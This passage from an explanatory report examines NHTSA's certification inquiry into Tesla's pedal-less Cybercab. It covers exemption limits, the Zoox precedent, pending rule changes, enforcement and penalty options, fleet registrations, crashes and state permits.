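Stan reported on September 4 that, according to NHTSA, Tesla had not asked for an exemption before the launch. Tesla probably has not applied since, because NHTSA announces each application in the Federal Register and coverage of the inquiry mentions no such announcement.

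Except in hardship cases, an exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period. NHTSA's guidance, which isn't legally binding, counts vehicles that a manufacturer operates commercially on public roads, such as those carrying paying passengers. Under that guidance, Tesla could not have avoided the limit by keeping the cars and selling only rides.

Axios wrote that Elon Musk's strategy for autonomous driving depends on producing millions of Cybercabs. Producing one million would take 400 years at 2,500 a year.

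However, the limit would not have prevented the September launch. NHTSA estimated that its inquiry covered 1,000 cars, fewer than half of one year's allowance. Tesla could have begun under an exemption and expanded once the rules changed. But it would have had difficulty exceeding the 2,500-car limit, because it would already have conceded that the foot-brake rule applied to the Cybercab and could hardly have certified additional identical cars as compliant.

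Congress wrote the limit into the Safety Act, so NHTSA cannot raise it. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the limit in stages to 100,000 vehicles a year, but the Senate never passed a matching bill. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, again pointed to "legislative momentum" in this area. Congress had not raised the limit by September, when Axios described 2,500 as the legal maximum. A higher limit would not by itself legalize the Cybercab, because Tesla would still have to apply for an exemption and make its safety case.

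### How Zoox went from self-certification to an exemption

In 2022 Zoox self-certified its carriage-style robotaxi, saying it had designed the vehicle to meet the existing rules without an exemption or any change in the standards. NHTSA sent Zoox a Special Order that year and opened a formal audit query in 2023. Press reports often date the investigation to 2022, presumably counting from NHTSA's first questions.

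According to Axios, the two sides were in a standoff for about two years, until Zoox said it would seek an exemption after all. Zoox had few other options at the time because it built its vehicles in the United States, which ruled out the special exemption NHTSA offered to importers, and the general exemption was slow. NHTSA has since conceded that its traditional process for such applications was "inadequate" for making timely decisions on driverless vehicles.

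In April 2025 NHTSA opened the special exemptions to American-built vehicles. Zoox applied in June and received the first one on August 6, after what Transport Topics' *NHTSA Exempts Amazon's Steering-Wheel-Free Zoox Robotaxi* described as a lengthy back-and-forth with the agency. NHTSA's letter describes the demonstration as a trial ride-hailing service on routes Zoox had listed, from which the company would learn how early riders responded.

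The trade publication Just Auto reported that the exemption effectively closed the investigation, and that Zoox had to remove or conceal any claim that its vehicles met all applicable standards. No court had ruled on Zoox's legal arguments, but NHTSA would hardly have made Zoox do this if it had agreed that the vehicles complied.

Zoox still needed permission to operate commercially. It had applied for a general exemption by January 2026, when it answered NHTSA's follow-up questions about the application. NHTSA published the application on March 11, took comments until April 10, and granted the exemption on July 31.

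According to NHTSA (2026), the exemption covers parts of all eight standards in Zoox's request, including three on window glass and crash protection. It runs until July 31, 2028, and allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year, so Zoox can build at most 5,000 before it has to renew.

According to Carrier Management (2026), the exemption also bars Zoox from selling the vehicles to the public and requires it to report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road and to keep its remote operators in the United States. Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, said the agency could withdraw the exemption "if we see major safety issues". He also said the Zoox vehicle's systems exceeded the equivalent performance requirements for a compliant vehicle, but that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would operate appropriately.

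### What the Zoox case suggests about Tesla

Both companies certified a car with no pedals or mirrors under the existing rules, and NHTSA asked them many of the same questions. Based on the earlier case, Tesla and NHTSA will probably have a long exchange that ends in an exemption, with no ruling on who read the standards correctly.

Tesla has more to lose from an exemption than Zoox did. Zoox could not charge for robotaxi rides until it dropped its claim of compliance and received the 2026 exemption. Tesla charged passengers from the start and began selling Cybercabs in November. If it accepted an exemption on Zoox's terms, it would have to stop private sales and limit production to a small fraction of its factory's capacity.

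Tesla also had an easier alternative to self-certification than Zoox did in 2022. By the time the Cybercab carried its first paying passengers, NHTSA had streamlined the exemption process and had just approved a comparable vehicle. If Tesla had applied when Zoox did, it might have received an exemption before its launch, covering more cars than it had at the time. Tesla's decision to skip the process looks more deliberate than Zoox's original decision to do so.

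NHTSA's current policy could help Tesla more than the Zoox precedent does. The agency has now proposed removing the brake pedal requirement, which it had not done when Zoox certified its vehicle, and both NHTSA and the Department of Transportation want driverless cars on the road quickly. Axios described Tesla as betting that its reading of the rules will survive, or that Washington will change them before the disagreement matters. An inquiry as long as the Zoox standoff would last until about September 2028, which could give Washington enough time to change the rules.

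Transport Topics (2026) reported that General Motors stopped work on its Origin, another vehicle without manual controls, in 2024, partly because it was unsure how regulators would treat the missing controls.

### The eight rulemakings

The Department of Transportation's agenda, released on July 7, 2026, includes NHTSA's eight sets of rule changes. They affect ten standards, because two of the sets cover two standards each, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

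| Standard | Planned change for driverless cars without manual controls | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 102, shift position | No display of the gear position | Proposed March 16 |
| FMVSS 103 and 104, windshield defrosting and wiping | Neither standard would apply | Proposed March 16 |
| FMVSS 110, tyre information | The placard goes on the left side if the car has no "driver's side" | Proposed April 1 |
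| FMVSS 135, brakes | No brake pedal | Proposed June 26 |
| FMVSS 108, lamps | No unnecessary manual controls; optional cyan lamps | Proposal announced October 23 |
| FMVSS 111, rear visibility | A test of whether the car detects objects behind it | Planned |
| FMVSS 126, stability control | Requirements that do not assume a steering wheel | Planned |
| FMVSS 201 and 208, crash protection | Changes to the rules on sun visors and warning labels | Planned |

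In September, NHTSA hoped to finish them within months, but there is no public sign that it had finished any of them by early December.

That would be fast. In May 2025 NHTSA proposed deleting FMVSS 205(a), an obsolete standard for window glass in vehicles built before November 2006. Nobody commented, yet the agency did not publish the final rule until June 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). If the brake proposal took as long, the final rule would come out around June 2027. NHTSA cares much more about the brake rule, so it may move faster, but it also has to answer objections and suggestions.

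Tesla would need several of these changes to take effect, because a final brake rule would remove the largest obstacle but the mirrors and the turn signal would remain obstacles. NHTSA wrote in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* that once it has updated the standards, "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary". In that case, the limit of 2,500 would no longer matter for a car like the Cybercab.

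#### Brake pedals

Under the brake proposal, cars with manually operated driving controls would still need a foot control for the brakes. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, vehicles without manual controls, designed to be driven exclusively by automated driving systems, would no longer need a pedal.

According to NHTSA, the proposal would revise the braking standard's definitions, warning lights, performance requirements and test procedures while maintaining its current level of safety. Tesla would therefore still have to show that the Cybercab's software can stop the car, and NHTSA would have a test designed for cars without a brake pedal.

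A car with a socket for a temporary plug-in pedal might not count as a car without manual controls, depending on how NHTSA words the final definition. If Tesla has told NHTSA that every Cybercab can take removable controls, the company has a strong interest in that definition. The Cybercab test variants with a steering wheel and pedals would presumably still need the pedals.

After publishing the proposal on June 26, NHTSA (2026) extended the comment period by 30 days at the request of a law firm, Varnum.

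#### Lighting

NHTSA announced its lighting proposal on October 23, while Tesla was preparing its answer to the Special Order. Press coverage focused on the cyan lamps, which would show other road users that a car is driving itself. Potter reported in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that the lamps would be optional and would come on only when nobody in the car is expected to watch the road.

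NHTSA's proposal would also eliminate unnecessary manual controls, according to *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (Garner-Bunch, 2026). This part of the proposal is less noticed but matters more for the Cybercab's certification. The controls presumably include the hand control for the turn signal, which the agency told Google in 2016 it could not remove by interpretation.

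Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, suggested that the proposal favours Tesla and described Tesla as the only company with a car that has no steering wheel. Zoox also has such a car, and needed an exemption from the same standard. The change would certainly help Tesla, but NHTSA announced its plans for the lighting standard before it opened the Cybercab inquiry.

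Potter wrote that comments would be due 30 days after the proposal appeared in the Federal Register. So the comment period could not have closed before late November, and a final rule by early December was very unlikely.

#### Mirrors and the rear image

Of the three standards that pose the most obvious problems for Tesla, NHTSA has made the least progress in rewriting the one on rear visibility. It has announced what it intends to do but has apparently not published a proposal.

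According to Sidley, the agenda includes plans for "functional requirements pertaining to detection of the test cylinders" for cars without human drivers. Testers place these cylinders behind the car. The car would apparently pass if its system detected them, whether or not a screen displayed them. This would address NHTSA's 2016 objection to Google that software has no eye position.

The quoted plan does not mention mirrors, although NHTSA's list describes the update as covering both mirrors and the rearview display. Until the agency publishes the text, it is unclear whether a car like the Cybercab would need no mirrors or would have to meet a new requirement for detecting traffic beside it.

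#### Controls and displays

NHTSA's July list of planned updates includes FMVSS 101, on controls and displays, which is not among the ten standards in Sidley's account. The agency may have added it to one of the eight rulemakings or be planning a ninth, but it has announced only that it intends to update the standard. This delay matters less to Tesla than the others because the current FMVSS 101 is probably the easiest standard for it to meet.

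The proposal on the gear display is further along. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) would exempt cars without manual driving controls from the display requirement but leave the rest of the standard in place. NHTSA proposed to exempt such cars entirely from the windshield defrosting and wiping standards, reasoning that nobody in them needs a clear windshield to drive.

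No standard expressly requires a steering wheel, so NHTSA has to change the provisions that assume one, mainly those on turn signals and stability control. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute has helped the agency find these provisions. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the institute's four-volume study, completed in December 2025, on how to adapt the standards to driverless designs.

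#### Standards for the driving itself

None of the eight rulemakings would set a standard for how well an automated driving system drives. NHTSA began work on such standards in March 2026, and in July it announced a three-year, $5 million research partnership to support them. Sidley doubted that the agency would finish the standards under the current administration.

NHTSA will therefore probably remove the old equipment rules several years before it has driving rules to replace them. Until then, a company could certify a car like the Cybercab without an exemption, so NHTSA could not set conditions on its operation, as it could with Zoox. The agency could still investigate crashes and order recalls for safety defects.

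### Whether a new rule would cure cars already built

A new rule would not, by itself, make an older car compliant. Section 30112 covers vehicles "manufactured on or after the date an applicable motor vehicle safety standard" takes effect, and requires them to comply with that standard. A Cybercab that Tesla built in August 2026 therefore had to meet the present foot-brake rule, if that rule applied to it, because no replacement had taken effect.

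The same principle applies to the certification label. Under NHTSA's rules, the label states that the vehicle conforms to the standards "in effect on the date of manufacture shown above", so a rule issued in 2027 cannot make that statement true of a car built in 2026.

A later rule also would not erase an earlier violation. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court allowed the government to prosecute people for breaking a wartime price regulation that it had since revoked. If the Cybercab did not comply in September 2026, Tesla broke the law when it put the cars into service, and NHTSA could still seek penalties after dropping the pedal requirement.

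NHTSA would also have trouble making a new rule retroactive. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to do that. The Safety Act instead normally requires at least 180 days between a new standard and its effective date, but NHTSA can shorten this period for good cause. The agency's deletion of the old window-glass standard took effect about a month after publication.

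Tesla has a better argument about cars it has built but not yet sold, because section 30112 also regulates sales. Suppose Tesla builds a Cybercab in December 2026 and sells it in 2028, after the pedal rule is no longer in force. Tesla could argue that no applicable standard requires a pedal on the day of the sale. NHTSA could reply that the statute applies the standards in force when the car was made. The wording favours NHTSA, but the agency could avoid the dispute by stating in the new rule that manufacturers may use it for unsold cars. A court might accept this provision as governing only future sales.

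The answer also depends on the inapplicability argument. If the foot-brake rule never applied to the Cybercab, the older cars have nothing to cure.

In practice, a new rule could protect the older cars from a recall without making them compliant. NHTSA would find it hard to justify ordering Tesla to fit pedals to thousands of taxis while new ones left the factory without them. The Safety Act also lets a manufacturer ask to be excused from a recall if a noncompliance is inconsequential to safety, and Tesla could cite the new rule as evidence that its noncompliance is inconsequential.

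An exemption might now be a more direct solution. Until July 2026, NHTSA's regulations limited exemptions to vehicles built on or after the date of the exemption, so one granted after the launch could not have covered the cars already in Austin. On July 31, NHTSA removed that restriction with immediate effect, leaving its administrator to decide which vehicles an exemption covers. The agency invited public comments afterwards and extended the deadline by 30 days at the request of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group (NHTSA, 2026).

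Tesla could therefore ask NHTSA to exempt Cybercabs it has already built. It would have to concede that they do not meet at least one standard, and nothing NHTSA has announced suggests that an exemption would excuse rides Tesla sold before receiving it. The 1,000 cars in NHTSA's estimate are within the annual limit of 2,500, but if Tesla builds more than that in 12 months, an exemption could not cover them all.

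## What NHTSA has done since and what it can still do

NHTSA has Tesla's sealed answers but has not announced any conclusions about them. News coverage through December 5, 2026, five weeks after the extended deadline, includes no reports of follow-up questions, a vehicle test, a finding or closure of the audit query. It also includes no public comment on the answers from NHTSA or the Transportation Department. The last reported event in the audit query is Tesla's response and confidentiality claim, which Rivers described on November 6. NHTSA can write to a manufacturer without announcing it, so it may have sent Tesla an unreported letter.

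This silence is not approval, because NHTSA never approves cars under self-certification. The Safety Act sets no deadline for challenging a certificate, though the government generally has five years to sue for civil penalties. It could therefore still seek them in the summer of 2031 for Cybercabs that entered service in September 2026.

NHTSA's silence is not a bad sign for Tesla either, because five weeks is a short time to check answers to 21 requests, probably with test data and drawings. The agency's dispute with Zoox lasted years. It also works slowly on other Tesla matters, according to *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026). On December 4 it rejected a request to recall an estimated 2.2 million Teslas over an alleged electronics flaw, which it had been reviewing since June 2023.

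### A petition about speeding near schools

NHTSA has a second file open on the Cybercab, about how the car drives. On September 23 the agency received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break posted speed limits in active school zones. Anyone may petition NHTSA to investigate a possible safety defect. The agency opened DP26010 on October 9 to decide whether to grant the request. NHTSA's opening document, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), covers Cybercabs and Model Y taxis from the 2026 model year with the automated driving system engaged.

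There is little evidence so far. The petitioner supplied three video links. NHTSA counted four incidents, three from social media and one from a complaint in its own system, which may be the petition itself. The agency recorded no crashes, injuries or deaths.

NHTSA is supposed to rule on a petition within 120 days of receiving it, so a decision on this one is due by about January 21, 2027, according to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*. NHTSA may well miss that date, since the sudden-acceleration petition took about three and a half years. No decision on DP26010 had been reported by December 5. If the agency grants the petition, it will open a formal defect investigation, which could lead to a recall.

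No federal motor vehicle safety standard (FMVSS) requires a car to obey speed limits, so speeding past a school does not violate one. It may break state traffic law, and it may show a safety defect. To order a recall for a defect, NHTSA has to show an unreasonable risk to safety. Under the federal appeals court decision in *United States v. General Motors* (1975), it usually also has to show more than a trivial number of failures, so three videos would do little to support a recall.

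NHTSA would not need any incidents to establish a noncompliance. If FMVSS 135 requires a foot control and Tesla builds every Cybercab without one, a single car is enough evidence. Tesla could probably correct a speeding defect with a software update, but an update could not add a pedal. The Model Y taxis have pedals, a steering wheel and mirrors, so they do not raise the Cybercab's certification problem, but they could have the same driving defect.

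Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) compares the petition with NHTSA's investigation of Waymo, the leading US robotaxi operator, over cars that failed to slow or stop fully for school buses.

The petition file also gives reason to doubt NHTSA's count of Cybercabs. In September, the agency gave a figure of 1,000 for Cybercabs alone, but in October it estimated that the file covers 1,000 vehicles, including Model Ys. Both estimates can be right only if they are very rough or cover different groups of cars. Lambert suggested that the October figure might come from Tesla's Texas registrations, which include cars not in active service.

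### The possible outcomes

The Safety Act has no procedure for suspending a car's certification while NHTSA investigates, so the last column of the table shows whether each step would itself stop the cars. Whether Tesla was entitled to put them into service is a separate question, because it is unlawful to introduce a car that fails an applicable standard into commerce, whether or not NHTSA has said so.

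| Outcome | Legal basis | Who decides | Would it stop the cars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the inquiry | NHTSA's discretion over its investigations | NHTSA | No |
| More questions | Section 30166 | NHTSA, through its chief counsel for a Special Order | No |
| Compliance tests | Section 30166 | NHTSA's compliance office | No |
| Initial decision of noncompliance | Section 30118(a) | NHTSA's administrator or a delegate | No |
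| Final decision of noncompliance | Section 30118(b) | The administrator, after hearing from Tesla and others | Not by itself, but it leads to a recall order |
| Recall | Sections 30118 to 30120 | Tesla, or NHTSA by order | Not private cars; unclear for Tesla's taxis |
| Inconsequentiality petition | Sections 30118(d) and 30120(h) | NHTSA, after public comment | No |
| Settlement | Section 30165 for penalties, and agreement for the rest | NHTSA and Tesla | Only if the terms say so |
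| Civil penalties | Section 30165 | NHTSA may settle the amount; otherwise a court | No |
| Court case | Section 30163 | The Department of Justice sues and a federal judge rules | Only if the judge issues an injunction |

### Closure, more questions and tests

NHTSA could close the inquiry because Tesla's answers satisfied it, or because a new rule or an exemption made the dispute less important. The second outcome would leave unresolved whether Tesla had read the old standards correctly. When the agency closes a defect investigation, it commonly states that the closure is not a finding that no defect exists. If it used similar wording here, Tesla would not have a ruling in its favour, and NHTSA could take up the question again.

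NHTSA may well ask Tesla further questions. If Tesla listed several standards as inapplicable, for example, NHTSA might ask for the engineering evidence behind each claim. It could request this in an ordinary information request or a second Special Order.

For routine compliance tests, NHTSA buys new cars on the open market and sends them to contract laboratories. It could not buy a Cybercab that way before November, when Tesla began selling to selected customers. The agency can also inspect cars that Tesla owns. An inspector could check in minutes whether a car had a foot control or an outside mirror. Measuring the stopping distance would be harder, because the laboratory would have to apply the brakes without a pedal and would probably need Tesla's help.

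None of these tests could determine whether the foot-brake rule applies to a driverless car. If Tesla's defence depends on that question, NHTSA will eventually have to decide it as a matter of law.

### From an initial decision to a recall

An initial decision of noncompliance would be NHTSA's first formal statement that the Cybercab breaks a standard. The agency could base it on tests, an inspection or its wider investigation. Under the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *49 USC 30118*, NHTSA would have to notify Tesla immediately, send it the information behind the decision and publish a notice in the Federal Register.

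Tesla and any other interested person could then submit information and arguments, usually with the option of presenting them at a public meeting. If the administrator still found a noncompliance, he would have to order Tesla to notify owners and remedy it. NHTSA rarely gets this far, because manufacturers usually agree to a recall first.

Tesla may now be able to argue that it took reasonable care and had no reason to know that its cars fell short of the standards. An initial decision against Tesla would not stop any taxis, but it would make that argument much weaker for each Cybercab the company labelled and put into service afterward.

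Tesla could also start a recall itself. A manufacturer that decides in good faith that its vehicles do not comply must notify NHTSA within five working days, and later the owners. It must then provide a free remedy of its choice: repairing the car, replacing it with an identical or reasonably equivalent one, or refunding the purchase price minus a reasonable allowance for depreciation. If it chooses repair but doesn't fix a car properly within a reasonable time, it must replace the car or refund the buyer. Under the statute, failing to repair a car within 60 days of receiving it is evidence that the company took too long.

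These remedies suit private buyers better than Tesla's own fleet, where Tesla would be paying any refund to itself. For the cars it owns, Tesla's practical options would be to add the missing equipment, obtain an exemption that covers them, or retire them.

A private owner may normally keep driving a recalled car, but a company with at least 35 rental cars must stop renting out any that are under recall until they are repaired. The law covers cars rented "without a driver" for less than four months. Congress wrote those words with ordinary rental cars in mind, but a lawyer could argue that they also describe a Cybercab. Tesla could reply that it sells rides rather than renting out cars, and that NHTSA itself has called the software the driver.

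### Asking NHTSA to excuse the noncompliance

A manufacturer can avoid a recall by persuading NHTSA that a noncompliance is inconsequential to safety. It normally has 30 days to petition after determining that the noncompliance exists, and NHTSA must invite public comment before ruling. The manufacturer does not have to remedy the cars while the petition is pending.

Tesla recently lost such a case, which Popa (2026) describes in *Tesla recalls 20,349 cars after NHTSA rejects its headlight defence*. FMVSS 108 limits low-beam headlights to 125 candela in one part of the beam. Some of Tesla's lamps measured up to 230.1 candela there, about 84 percent over the limit. Tesla argued that the extra light was outside a driver's natural line of sight and posed no risk of glare. NHTSA replied that Tesla's evidence came only from ideal conditions, while the limits also guard against glare in rain, snow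 and fog. The agency refused the petition in July 2026, after Tesla had argued its case for a year, and Tesla then recalled the cars.

Tesla would have a different argument for the Cybercab, that a missing pedal doesn't affect safety when nobody in the car is supposed to brake. But it would first have to concede that the cars don't meet the standard, which it has refused to do.

The petition also would not cover the taxis Tesla still owns. NHTSA routinely limits its decisions on such petitions to vehicles the manufacturer no longer controlled when it determined they were noncompliant. A successful petition spares the company from notifying owners and repairing their cars, but does not lift the ban on selling noncompliant vehicles or introducing them into commerce.

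### A settlement

NHTSA and Tesla could settle at any stage. The agency often settles through a consent order, in which a company agrees to pay a penalty, report regularly or change its practices. In 2024 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, agreed to pay $1.5 million and submit to closer oversight after failing to report fully on a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

A Cybercab settlement might include a penalty, an exemption for cars already built, and a limit on new ones until the rules change. Tesla would probably resist the limit more than the penalty. By settling, NHTSA could avoid the risk that a judge would accept the inapplicability argument and let every other manufacturer use it.

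### What a penalty could cost

The maximum penalty for a vehicle that breaks the certification rules is $27,874 per violation, according to eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49*. NHTSA used the same amount in the Special Order as a daily fine for not answering, but here the regulation counts each vehicle as a separate violation. For 1,000 Cybercabs, the calculation is:

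1,000 cars × $27,874 per car = $27,874,000

This assumes one violation per car. The regulation covers both the ban on noncomplying vehicles and the ban on false certificates, so NHTSA might try to count two per car, for a total of about $55.7 million. If only the 45 Cybercabs registered in Texas just after the launch counted, the total at one violation each would be about $1.25 million.

The cap for a related series of violations is also the same as in the Special Order, $139,356,994, and Tesla would reach it at the 5,000th violation. Additional cars in the same series of violations would not increase the fine. If Tesla built 125,000 noncomplying Cybercabs, slightly less than the yearly capacity it has claimed for its factory, the maximum penalty would be about $1,115 a car. The fine therefore deters Tesla less as production grows, and a recall or an injunction would worry the company more.

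NHTSA would probably seek less than the maximum penalty. Its *Civil Penalty Factors* (2016) explains how the agency interprets the factors that determine a penalty or settlement. Under the Safety Act, these include the severity of the risk, whether anyone was injured, the number of vehicles and what the company knew of its obligations. The certification inquiry cites no injury, which is a reason for a low penalty. But NHTSA also has a reason to seek more, because it gave its view of the foot-brake rule in a 2016 letter to Google, and Tesla could hardly claim that this view was obscure.

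### If the dispute went to court

NHTSA would need the Department of Justice to bring most court cases against Tesla, including suits to enforce a recall order, collect a penalty that Tesla refused to pay, or obtain an injunction. Where practicable, NHTSA must first warn Tesla and let it present its views. It must also give Tesla a reasonable opportunity to comply, unless the violation is knowing and wilful.

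An injunction is the surest federal means of stopping the cars. A court can prohibit the sale of a noncomplying vehicle, or its introduction into commerce, if the noncompliance is discovered before the first genuine retail purchase. No one has bought the taxis in Tesla's own fleet, so an injunction could cover them. Tesla might object that the cars it already operates entered commerce long ago, leaving nothing to prohibit. A judge who agreed might still stop Tesla from adding more cars to the fleet.

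Tesla could also defy a recall order and defend its reading of the standards in court. NHTSA could then order it to send owners a provisional notice saying that the agency had found a noncompliance and Tesla disputed it. If Tesla lost, it could face penalties for not notifying owners. A judge could suspend the recall order during the case only if Tesla's refusal was reasonable and Tesla was likely to win.

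### Enforcement or a holding step

NHTSA may be pursuing a real case against Tesla, or it may be keeping the inquiry open until new rules make the case unnecessary. Its early conduct looks like enforcement. The agency opened the inquiry on the day of the launch and demanded sworn answers a week later, and Axios took the investigation as evidence that it was not ignoring the issue. NHTSA would hardly have needed test results that Tesla itself considered invalid if it were only waiting for the new rules. The headlight case shows that the current leadership will hold Tesla to a technical equipment rule, although in that case Tesla had already admitted the breach and NHTSA was not proposing to abolish the limit.

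The first reason to see NHTSA's response as a holding step is that the agency is trying to change the brake rule. Delay helps Tesla, because its taxis keep earning fares while the new rule gets closer. NHTSA also granted more than half of the extra time Tesla requested, and there is no public sign that it asked Tesla to pause the service or asked the Department of Justice to seek an injunction. But NHTSA can't suspend the cars itself, so its failure to stop them in three months is weak evidence of leniency.

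NHTSA's inaction on the foot brake is more telling, because it knew on September 3 that the Cybercab had no permanent pedal and had rejected the inapplicability argument for that rule ten years earlier. It could have issued an initial decision on this point without waiting for Tesla's data. One good reason to wait is that Tesla might have certified the cars with temporary pedals, which would change the legal question, and NHTSA could not be sure until it received Tesla's answers. It has had those answers for only about five weeks, which is too short a time to show that it is stalling. For now, its conduct best fits an agency that is building a case it could bring but would prefer not to need.

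## Rides, expansion and private sales while the inquiry is open

Tesla has kept expanding the Cybercab service during the inquiry. The cars have carried paying passengers in Austin since September 3, 2026, and Tesla added Dallas in November. It has also begun taking orders from private buyers, though news coverage through December 5 mentions no deliveries.

### Where passengers can ride

Customers use the same app for Cybercabs and Tesla's older robotaxis, which are Model Ys. The app chooses between them based on which cars are free and how many people are travelling, according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026). Figures for Tesla's robotaxis as a whole therefore provide little information about the Cybercab.

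On Tesla's October 21 earnings call, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI work, said the Dallas service would start the next month. A video later showed more than 50 Cybercabs in a Dallas car park. On November 19, Kothari reported in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that the rollout had begun.

At that point Tesla ran Cybercabs only in Austin and Dallas. It served Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando and Miami with Model Ys, and in the San Francisco Bay Area human drivers supervised its cars. If NHTSA or a court took the Cybercab off the road, Tesla could still offer rides in all these places, because the Model Y has a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors.

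Tesla at first stopped Cybercab rides in Austin at 11 p.m. but now offers robotaxi rides around the clock in every city it serves, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026).

### How many Cybercabs there are

Tesla has not published the number of Cybercabs in service. The best substitute is the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' register of autonomous vehicles.

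| Date in 2026 | Cybercabs registered in Texas |
|---|---|
| Launch, early September | 45 |
| End of October | 573 |
| November 17 | 773 |
| November 26 | 1,107 |

The two middle figures come from *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a report on the Texas records by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The last comes from Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026), and IT之家's *特斯拉Cybercab得州注册量突破1000辆，感恩节单日注册285辆创纪录* (2026) gives the same total.

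Hale reports that riders had logged 518 different Cybercabs, or 47 percent of those registered. Riders cannot have spotted every car, so the number on the road is probably higher. Registered cars that aren't carrying passengers may be parked or waiting for service to start in a new city.

Tesla evidently registers Cybercabs in large batches, so the register also gives an uneven picture of growth. Tesla added none between the end of October and November 17, then registered 200 in one afternoon and another 285 on Thanksgiving Day. Those two days account for 485 of the 534 cars added after October. A gap of two or three weeks is therefore weak evidence that the company had paused, even though this one began just as its answers to NHTSA fell due.

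By late November the registered fleet was about 25 times as large as at the launch and had passed NHTSA's September estimate of 1,000 cars. It was less than half of the 2,500 cars a year that an exemption would have allowed, and less than half a week's output at the capacity Tesla claims for its Austin factory. Each added car also raises Tesla's maximum possible penalty, which would be about $30.9 million for 1,107 Cybercabs at one violation each.

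### Crashes and stuck cars

Loynds counted eight Cybercab crashes by mid-November, using Electrek's analysis of NHTSA data. Four involved driverless cars in Austin. In the other four, in Austin, Philadelphia, Tampa and Lehi, Utah, a person was supervising a Cybercab with a steering wheel and brake pedal.

The driverless crashes appear to have been minor. One car hit a pothole at 5 mph, and another crossed a sidewalk and came down off the curb at 3 mph. In the other two crashes, another vehicle hit the Cybercab, once in a car park and once from behind in traffic. A brake pedal would hardly have helped in those two, but it might have let a passenger stop the car that crossed the sidewalk, if anyone was in it and reacted in time.

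The supervised cars crashed at higher speeds. One hit an SUV in Lehi at 11 mph, and another was in a collision with a passenger car in Florida at 53 mph. The report lists injuries in the Florida crash as "unknown".

Accounts of the injury crashes conflict on speed. Loynds describes a 5 mph crash in Austin that caused a "minor" injury and involved a hospital. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish report on the same eight crashes, says both injury crashes happened during high-speed tests with a test driver on board. Both supervised and unsupervised Cybercabs crashed in Austin, so the hospital case may well have involved a supervised car.

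Calculating a crash rate from the eight crashes would require the number of miles the Cybercabs drove. Tesla's first robotaxi safety report gives 608,130 miles without a safety monitor in Dallas from January 22 to October 18, but Model Ys drove those miles, since the Cybercab had not yet started there.

Some of the crashes across Tesla's whole robotaxi fleet happened while the company's staff were controlling a car remotely. Loynds notes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but a takeover that ended safely would not normally produce a crash report. Judging how risky takeovers are would require knowing how many there were in total.

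Remote control matters more for a Cybercab than for a Model Y, because nobody can get in and drive an ordinary Cybercab away. On November 4, Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, described a Cybercab that got stuck because a Waymo had turned right into the wrong lane. The Cybercab's screen kept displaying "Arriving soon".

In early October, a Cybercab lost its entire driver-side door panel in a crash in Philadelphia. Lambert wrote that it was unclear who was at fault (*Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash*, 2026).

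These incidents, like the petition about speeding in school zones, are not directly relevant to the certification inquiry, which concerns the car's equipment rather than how it drives.

### State permission

Federal standards govern how manufacturers build cars, while states decide whether and how those cars may operate on their roads. Kothari says Tesla is concentrating on Texas and Florida because lighter regulation there lets it add cars and expand its service areas faster than elsewhere.

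A 2025 Texas law requires a company to get authorization from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before carrying passengers commercially in driverless cars. Among other things, the company must state that its cars have an automated driving system "in compliance with" federal law and the federal safety standards.

That condition ties the Texas service to the question NHTSA is examining. If the agency found that the Cybercab did not comply, Texas officials would have a reason to revisit the authorization, and they might be able to stop the taxis sooner than NHTSA, which would have to go to court. But the Texas condition concerns the automated driving system, and no federal standard governs how such a system drives, so Tesla could argue that a missing pedal is a fault in the car and not in the system. This argument would be weaker in Florida, which requires the autonomous vehicle itself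 to keep meeting the applicable federal standards.

California is stricter about who may run a driverless service. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits to test and deploy the cars, and its Public Utilities Commission issues separate permits to carry passengers. A manufacturer applying to deploy driverless cars must also certify that they meet the federal standards or show that it has an exemption. Without an exemption, Tesla would have to repeat its disputed claim to another regulator before it could run Cybercabs commercially there. *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) includes a photograph of a Cybercab on a highway near Palo Alto on September 19, but the photograph is not evidence that Tesla runs a passenger service there.

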